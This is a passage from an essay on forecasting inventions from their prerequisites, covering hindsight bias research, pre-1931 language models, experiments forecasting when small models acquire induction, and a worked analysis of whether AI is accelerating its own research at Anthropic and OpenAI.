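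The gain for large quantities is also smaller than MacGregor and Armstrong suggest. Dividing one error factor by the other gives a median improvement of about four times. They describe the improvement as roughly twentyfold because they subtracted the factors instead.

These experiments tested estimates of quantities, whereas a forecaster with a list of conditions multiplies probabilities of yes-or-no events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for tests of multiplying such probabilities and found almost none. It relies on a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, in which splitting a problem into parts helped only with forecasts based on a series of past figures. In one study, people forecast better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal variation and the random part separately. The review also reports a warning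 that splitting can make forecasts worse when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when people tire from making too many judgements. The post estimates that four forecasters could run a first experiment, with 70 forecasts, in under six hours.

Until somebody does, the results for quantities are only a rough guide. They suggest that splitting helps most when people have no feel for the answer, which for probabilities may mean very rare events. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the chance of dying of botulism in a given year as one such extreme value, though they did not test it. The experiments do not show that multiplying ten estimates is more accurate than making one when a forecaster would put the outcome between 20 and 80 per cent.

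Conditions can also be used to find out which events a forecaster should watch. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled general forecasters. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of the extinction risk if it did or did not happen.

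A forecaster's current estimate has to be consistent with the estimates they would hold if a warning event did or did not happen. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 per cent and gives a warning event a 20 per cent chance might raise their estimate to 3 per cent if the event happens. They must then lower it to 0.5 per cent if it does not, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. An event is a useful signal only if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a good deal.

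By this measure, the new questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffectual response to them. McCaslin and colleagues compared only 13 of their questions with ten from the platforms, and only eight people judged them. They also measured how much forecasters expect to learn, not whether their forecasts become more accurate. Once the first questions resolve in 2030, the researchers could check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

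## Hindsight bias and how to guard against it

People who do not write down their forecasts tend to believe afterwards that they predicted more than they did. Forecasters who reason from prerequisites are especially vulnerable to this hindsight bias, because most of what they know about prerequisites comes from inventions whose outcomes they already know.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a roughly 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. All the students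 then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the description.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

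Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using two historical events and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24, students who believed that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts the students considered important. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Listing prerequisites also involves judging which facts are relevant, so knowing the outcome can change what goes on the list.

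Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the average shift was 8.7 points.

Raising an estimate after the event can be correct, as Fischhoff and Beyth show with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Somebody draws four balls, putting each back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the fifth will be blue is 50 per cent. If it is blue, the estimate for the next draw should rise (to 57 per cent, if every mixture was equally likely at the start). The mistake is to claim that 57 per cent was the right estimate before the fifth draw. Fischhoff's students made a similar mistake when he asked them to ignore the outcome.

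Later reviews found a modest average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0 and 27 per cent of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This is close to the earlier result, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. At 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of the people who don't.

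Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The team that succeeded also repeated a 1977 experiment on surprise at scientific results and, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, found the bias in judgements about the future as well, with an effect of 0.40. The two failures are weak evidence against the hundred or so studies in the reviews, but they are a reason for forecasters not to subtract a constant 10.8 points from their estimates.

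### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Suppose a forecaster in June 2024 gave a 30 per cent chance that reasoning models would appear within a year. After they appeared and began to look like an obvious next step, the forecaster could make three separate mistakes: remembering the forecast as 60 per cent, thinking that reasoning models were bound to arrive when they did, and thinking that any competent observer could have predicted them. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) calls these memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability.

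Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated the memory error in a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

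The three mistakes do not always occur together. *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) examined political elections and found almost no correlation between misremembering a forecast and thinking the result foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations moved towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. People can also think an event was both inevitable and impossible to foresee. Blank and Nestler describe this reaction to Leipzig's failed Olympic bid in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*.

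The mistakes are separate, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. The belief in inevitability does the most harm to reasoning from prerequisites, because it makes necessary conditions look sufficient. Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows when people have a good causal story, and that a surprising outcome increases it only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and Von Collani base a theory of felt inevitability on this link. A list of conditions that were all in place before an invention is a very good causal story, so a forecaster who completes one may become more confident than the evidence justifies.

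### How the bias enters a list of prerequisites

Most histories of technology are about things that somebody eventually built. If a forecaster finds the same conditions before nine of ten famous breakthroughs, those conditions may have been just as common where no breakthrough followed. The mistake of treating them as predictive on this evidence comes from the choice of cases, so even someone with a perfect memory could make it. Hindsight makes the mistake harder to notice because the successes already seem fully explained.

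The forecaster may also copy the list of prerequisites from the route that succeeded. The Wrights controlled their aeroplane partly by twisting its wings, so someone working backwards from their success might list flexible wings as a condition of flight. Other builders soon got the same control from hinged flaps on rigid wings. Fischhoff compares reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turnings that face someone at the entrance. It also hides other routes through the maze. A list made this way will include conditions that only one route needed, and may omit obstacles that the successful inventors happened to avoid.

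Once an invention works, people forget the conditions that experts wrongly thought it needed. Nobody writing about the aeroplane today would list Newcomb's new metal as a requirement, and few writing about chess programs would list general intelligence. But experts once named both, and those mistakes are evidence about how far to trust experts' lists. Suppose experts name ten conditions for an outcome, and it happens while four of them are still missing. A historian who reconstructs the list afterwards may include only the other six and conclude that experts identify prerequisites almost perfectly, when four of the ten conditions were unnecessary.

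Finally, a forecaster who knows what a component later became may date it from its first appearance instead of from when people could use it. Robert Thomson patented an air-filled tyre in 1845, but it did not catch on, and Dunlop reinvented it 43 years later. A historian who treats 1845 as the date when the tyre condition was met will overestimate the delay before the mass-market bicycle by four decades. A forecaster who used that inflated delay would expect other inventions later than they will arrive. The remedy is to date the condition from when the component first met a set threshold for price and performance.

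### Why failures must be counted

A calculation shows how much difference the failures make. Suppose that a certain kind of breakthrough happens in 10 per cent of the cases in which people attempt it. The conditions on a forecaster's list held before 90 per cent of the breakthroughs, but also held in 60 per cent of comparable cases with no breakthrough. In 1,000 cases there are then 100 breakthroughs, 90 of them with the conditions in place, and 900 failures, 540 of them with the conditions in place. The chance of a breakthrough when the conditions hold is therefore

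90 / (90 + 540) = 14 per cent.

Finding every condition in place has raised the estimate only from 10 to about 14 per cent. The 90 per cent figure, which is all that a study of successes can provide, does not determine the answer. The result depends heavily on how often the conditions held among the failures:

| Share of failures in which the conditions held | Chance of a breakthrough when they hold |
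|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

A perfect list of prerequisites would not help much more. If the conditions had held before all 100 breakthroughs, and still in 60 per cent of the failures, the chance of a breakthrough when they hold would be 100 out of 640, or about 16 per cent. Their absence is more informative. In the original example, only 10 of the 370 cases without the conditions led to a breakthrough, so finding them missing lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to less than 3.

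To apply this calculation to real inventions, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a comparable failure. One way is to treat each decade in which people seriously attempted an invention as a separate case. The mechanical reaper would then provide several failures, since inventors tried and failed to build one for several decades.

The base rate and the failures must also come from the same set of cases. Suppose the forecaster adds 900 hopeless projects, such as attempts to square the circle, in which the conditions never held. The conditions now hold in only 30 per cent of failures, which makes the list look twice as good at telling successes from failures. But breakthroughs now make up only about 5 per cent of all cases, so the chance of a breakthrough when the conditions hold is still 90 out of 630, or about 14 per cent. Someone who combined the new 30 per cent with the old base rate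 of 10 per cent would overestimate that chance at 25 per cent.

### Warnings and written records

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work that followed Fischhoff's paper. Patent decisions pose a problem similar to the forecaster's. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, and the people who decide this have usually already seen the invention. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) found experimentally that hindsight distorts these decisions more than other legal judgements, and that warning jurors about it did not solve the problem. Judges did no better than jurors, and patent examiners did only slightly better, according to a summary on the 271 Patent Blog (2006).

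Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 review linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 review, which included more studies of expertise and defined it more strictly, found no relation.

A dated record largely prevents misremembering, because nobody has to recall what is on paper. To be useful later, it should include not just a probability but also the conditions that seemed to be missing, the threshold for each, and the evidence that would change the forecaster's mind. Eggsyntax, for example, named the disguised block puzzles as important evidence before o1-preview did well on them. The record also has to be public or complete. Otherwise, a forecaster could write twenty lists and later show people only the best one.

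Written records are much less effective against the belief that an outcome was inevitable. A forecaster can accept that an old estimate of 30 per cent is genuine and still conclude that it was foolish because the outcome was bound to happen.

### Imagining a different outcome

The best-known remedy for the feeling that an outcome was inevitable is to explain how things could have turned out otherwise. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

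Trying to think of too many alternatives can increase hindsight bias instead of reducing it. In several experiments, people asked for ten explanations for an outcome that did not occur showed more hindsight bias than people asked for two. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives.

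They call the strategy consistently effective, but the evidence is less clear. Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. That average could hide a good method among several useless ones, such as warnings. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports only limited evidence that the strategy improves doctors' reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that the strategy may work simply by pushing people towards a middling answer, which would help those who are too sure but mislead those who have good reason to be sure.

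A forecaster can limit that danger by asking about a precisely defined outcome. Deep Blue and Kasparov were level before the last game of their 1997 match, so it is easy to imagine Kasparov winning. It is much harder to imagine no computer beating a world champion by 2010, given how fast computers and chess programs were improving. The exercise should therefore make the forecaster much less confident about the date of the event, but barely less confident that it would happen.

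There is some evidence that people can partly recover an earlier point of view. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) asked people to judge the probability of an outcome first in hindsight and then as if they were looking ahead, and the second estimates were lower. This does not show that the second estimates matched those people would have given without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's students could not reproduce such estimates.

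### Judges who do not know the outcome

It is safer to ask people who do not know what happened. According to the 271 Patent Blog, Mandel proposed that juries in patent cases start from the existing technology and the problem to be solved, and decide what was obvious as if the invention did not exist. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a similar procedure for expert witnesses, which the English judge Lord Justice Arnold proposed. The experts first explain what people in the field generally knew. They then see the earlier documents and say which steps would have been obvious, and they see the patent only after that.

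A historian of technology could do the same by preparing files on several projects, each ending at a chosen date, and asking engineers which projects were close to success. The files would have to include failed projects and disguise any that the engineers might recognise. Such a test would work for an obscure industrial process but not for the aeroplane, because every engineer knows that people learned to fly. Engineers young enough not to recognise an old project may also know too little about the technology of its time to judge it.

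### Models trained only on old text

A language model might take the place of the uninformed judge if it has not been trained on later text. The model that Potter used to date inventions had been trained on text that revealed how all of them turned out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters that was trained only on text from before 1931, so it should have no information about later events. Its 260 billion training tokens came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Talkie's output describes a second world war as doubtful and the world of 2026 as one of steamships and railways.

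The team gave talkie short descriptions of historical events and measured surprise, meaning how low a probability the model assigned to the words. In an extract in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, the team explains that surprise rose after the cut-off date, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Part of the rise may have little to do with forecasting, because descriptions of later events use names and words that hardly existed in 1930.

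A forecaster could ask such a model what space travel or an electronic computer would require, and compare its answer with what each turned out to need. The model's training text would not describe the route that worked. But the person choosing the questions knows the outcome and may ask only about things that were later built, so the questions should also include technologies that people expected in 1930 and never got. A poor answer would also be hard to interpret, because the model might be unable to work out something that an expert of the time could have foreseen. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* reports that the team compared talkie with a "modern twin", which should help to separate a lack of ability from a lack of later knowledge.

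Machine Heart also mentions leaked data. A scan of a book from 1920 can include a later preface, and a library can have the wrong date for a document. Even a few such texts could reveal an important outcome. Leaks could also come from later training. Talkie's developers used another language model to judge the chat version's answers, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If that judge was trained on recent text, it might have rewarded answers that fitted later knowledge. The version without this training is therefore safer for forecasting experiments. Researchers can look for leaks by testing whether the model gives unusually high probability to particular events after its cut-off, but this won't show whether it has a more general bias towards ideas that turned out to matter.

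### Forecasting when a model will acquire an ability

Unlike the history of flight, the training of a small AI model can be repeated many times, and a researcher can make sure some attempts fail. Howe (2026) did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to test a forecast made from a precursory capability.

He studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If one word has followed another earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts that it will follow again when the first word reappears. Models acquire induction abruptly during training. Shortly before this, part of the network learns to attend to the word just before the current one, which earlier researchers had identified as a step towards induction.

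Howe trained 30 small Transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the random seed, which fixes the chance element in training. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor crossed his threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. Models that acquired the precursor sooner also acquired induction sooner (rank correlation 0.977). The models' overall prediction error ranked them equally well, but only about 50 steps in advance, when the change was already under way.

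He also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten of them never saw a repeated sequence, and five had a single layer, which is too few for induction. The precursor did not reach the threshold in any of them, so the rule produced no false alarms. Howe's standard allowed false alarms in at most 5 per cent of such runs.

He then publicly recorded a fixed rule, that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor, and tested it once on each of two new sets of ten models. The forecast was right for all ten models in a set with wider networks and less repetition, and for nine of ten in a set that learned a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms on six more blocked models.

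Next, Howe tried to make the rule fail. He designed a language in which attending to the previous word is useful in itself, and trained ten more models that could not learn induction. The precursor appeared in all ten, as it did in every successful run in this language, so observing it gave no information about whether induction would follow. A researcher who looked only at successful runs would have kept the rule. Howe fixed it by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output. The combined rule produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ten that succeeded.

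The fixed delay failed too. When Howe halved either the size of each training update or the number of examples behind it, the gap between precursor and induction more than doubled. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that induction typically came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. He then recorded a predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times before doing five new runs, and induction fell within it in all five. This range is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, it covers 1,250 steps, while the original covered 300.

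Howe's samples are small. He had no false alarms in his 33 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9 per cent, and he would need 59 runs without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 5 per cent. A rule that is right only 70 per cent of the time would pass a test of five runs about one time in six. Howe worked alone with one graphics card, and he recorded his predictions in his own public repository instead of with an independent registry.

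The records are still useful because they include his mistakes. For example, he had predicted that the precursor would form even in models that never saw a repeated sequence, and it did not. He also reports that in earlier experiments with models trained on arithmetic, no rule could stay within the limit on false alarms. Some models that never succeeded showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before they succeeded.

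Howe tested his method on one ability, induction, mostly in models with two layers, and he does not claim that it works on frontier systems, the most advanced models that companies train. Researchers know a precursor for induction but not for most of the abilities that worry people. A company usually trains a frontier model once, so it has no similar runs from which to learn the usual delay and no blocked runs with which to measure false alarms. Any change in the training recipe could alter the timing. Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five sixths of the way to induction, or whether it would for another ability.

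He thinks the library of blocked runs is the most useful thing for companies to copy. To build their own, they would have to know what an ability requires well enough to remove that prerequisite. Howe could block induction by removing repeated text or a layer, but nobody has an equally clear method for preventing a large model from learning to carry out a cyberattack while leaving the rest of its training unchanged.

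## A full worked case: the automation of AI research

Howe could train the same small model many times and make some of the runs fail, but the AI industry will automate its own research at most once, so a forecaster has to judge the conditions while the attempt is under way. The question is whether AI systems will soon improve AI fast enough that each advance speeds up the next. Two publications in November 2026 gave outsiders much more evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI released figures on its researchers' use of AI.

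### Separating three outcomes

The outcome is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but that term is too vague to use in a forecast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost all technologies. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Three outcomes need separate forecasts.

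| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up human researchers | Progress is measurably faster than it would be without AI, though people still direct the work. |
| AI does research unaided | AI systems make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stop growing. |

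Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real quantity can do that, so the term describes the shape of the curve before some limit stops the growth.

AI that can do research without human help would not be enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could still slow down at a company staffed entirely by machines.

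Unaided research is also not clearly necessary for self-sustaining acceleration, which is defined with the number of human researchers held fixed, not at zero. If AI assistants made the same staff ever more productive, progress could feed on itself for a while, until the work that only people could do became the limit. The ability to work without people is therefore a prerequisite of unaided research but only an enabling condition of acceleration.

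### How much AI already speeds up research

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw results for unreleased models and records of training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

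METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have made its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

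Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. And the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

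Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

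A new technique could also speed up AI progress without AI speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result, because the earlier period in METR's comparison already includes their first year.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls in October, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. A survey of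 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May found median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast.

A large gain for each researcher can still be consistent with a much smaller one for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

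1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, she uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so a rate 2 to 3 times as high needs 4 to 9 times as much work.
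3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. After several months it might need to be about tenfold.

Cotra says this matches the employees' twelvefold estimate surprisingly well, but the result is very sensitive to METR's figure. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, the first two steps give a gain of about 2.6 times when the true acceleration is 1.3 times, and 25 times when it is 3 times. Almost any answer from the employees would have fallen inside that range.

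AI had therefore probably sped up research at Anthropic by October 2026, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. It is disputed whether the speedup had passed the company's own threshold. Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks this had already happened, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

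### Whether AI can do the research without people

According to METR, most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though there were signs that unaided work would soon matter more. The best figures on unaided work are in OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, finish the research tasks that staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

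Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to agents, rather than from better models. The average also covers tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of those to launch one, and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models.

These tasks are far shorter than a research project. An agent with an independent 46 per cent chance of completing each of five tasks would complete all five about 2 per cent of the time if nobody fixed its failures. In practice people do fix them, so the agents are useful long before they can work alone.

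Research judgement, the ability to choose a promising question and recognise a result that matters, is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind recent models had come from. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that some of those who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said an idea of his own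 began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some said the agents lacked "research taste", while one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

These accounts come from employees who know that the company will publish a summary. Outside evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's ideas. They also cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra review four attempts at autonomous research and find weaknesses in both taste and execution. That is a small sample, and the attempts predate the models that OpenAI's researchers were describing.

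OpenAI nevertheless classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is the company's judgement against its own threshold, and it does not mean the model can do research unaided.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Better algorithms make better models, and better models help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop must be to sustain an acceleration. The condition in their model is

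*r* × *s* × *c* > 1.

Here the factor *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort, *s* is the proportional rise in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch index, and *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient.

They take *r* to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data. The loop sustains itself if *s* is above 1 ÷ 6.5, meaning that one more point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

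To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude models improved by 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to a gain of 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. Models then gain about 4.5 points, and if each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, effort rises by 48 per cent. But at the historical rate of return, effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing, so other inputs would have to make up the difference.

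The verdict could change if *r* is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 2.5 to 10 times a year. Putting these into their formula, with research effort still tripling, gives the following thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

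On the highest estimate, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than assumed in the model, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises.

The 9 per cent figure also depends on engineers' own reports of their productivity. Technical workers in METR's survey reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If the engineers' productivity had risen by only that much, the gain would be about 2 to 4 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself.

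The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic does not settle whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff and compute were both growing at the time. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably increasing. A new model that doubled research effort while gaining fewer than about 4.5 points would pass their threshold.

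### Whether crossing the threshold would bring a jump

Progress would change little on the day the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain acceleration. Suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raised the output of new improvements by 1.1 per cent, just above the level needed. Algorithms would become ten times as efficient in about two years at the historical rate, but by then the growth rate would have risen by only 26 per cent, which noise in the benchmarks could easily hide. If output rose by 1.5 per cent instead, the growth rate would more than triple over the same tenfold gain in efficiency.

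A sharp rise could also be temporary. Suppose AI can improve only the part of a training process that uses half of the compute. Even if AI eliminated all the compute needed for that part, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary rise like this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new designs that have to be trained to find out whether they work.

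In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how long one trip round the loop takes. He calls this the generation time and argues that growth towards a vertical line requires it to shrink towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, an infinite number would fit into 30 months, much as infinitely many doublings did in Lifland and Jurkovic's model. But if training and testing a model always takes at least a month, the developers reach that minimum after eight generations and about 25 months, and complete only five more by month 30.

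Thirteen generations in 30 months could still change a great deal. Ord points to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. This would happen if, for example, each monthly generation multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last. The generation time is also the minimum wait between a discovery about training and the better AI researcher that results from it, so it plays much the same role as waiting time in forecasts of other inventions.

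Some evidence suggests that generations are already short. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. However, companies can train several models at once, so these dates do not show that each model helped to design the next.

### Compute, data and the possibility of a pause

Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure whether extra labour can replace such compute. If labour and compute can partly replace each other, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labour would make discovery about three times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed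 amount of compute to test, the extra labour would bring hardly any gain once the chips were fully in use.

AI agents that do research also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. When asked what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers think agents can replace colleagues better than they can replace chips.

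Since some algorithms help only at large scale, companies may also need more compute to benefit from what their AI systems discover. But better models bring in revenue, which companies use to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this economic loop is already operating at individual companies. It could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone, but that acceleration would not meet the definition above, which holds compute fixed.

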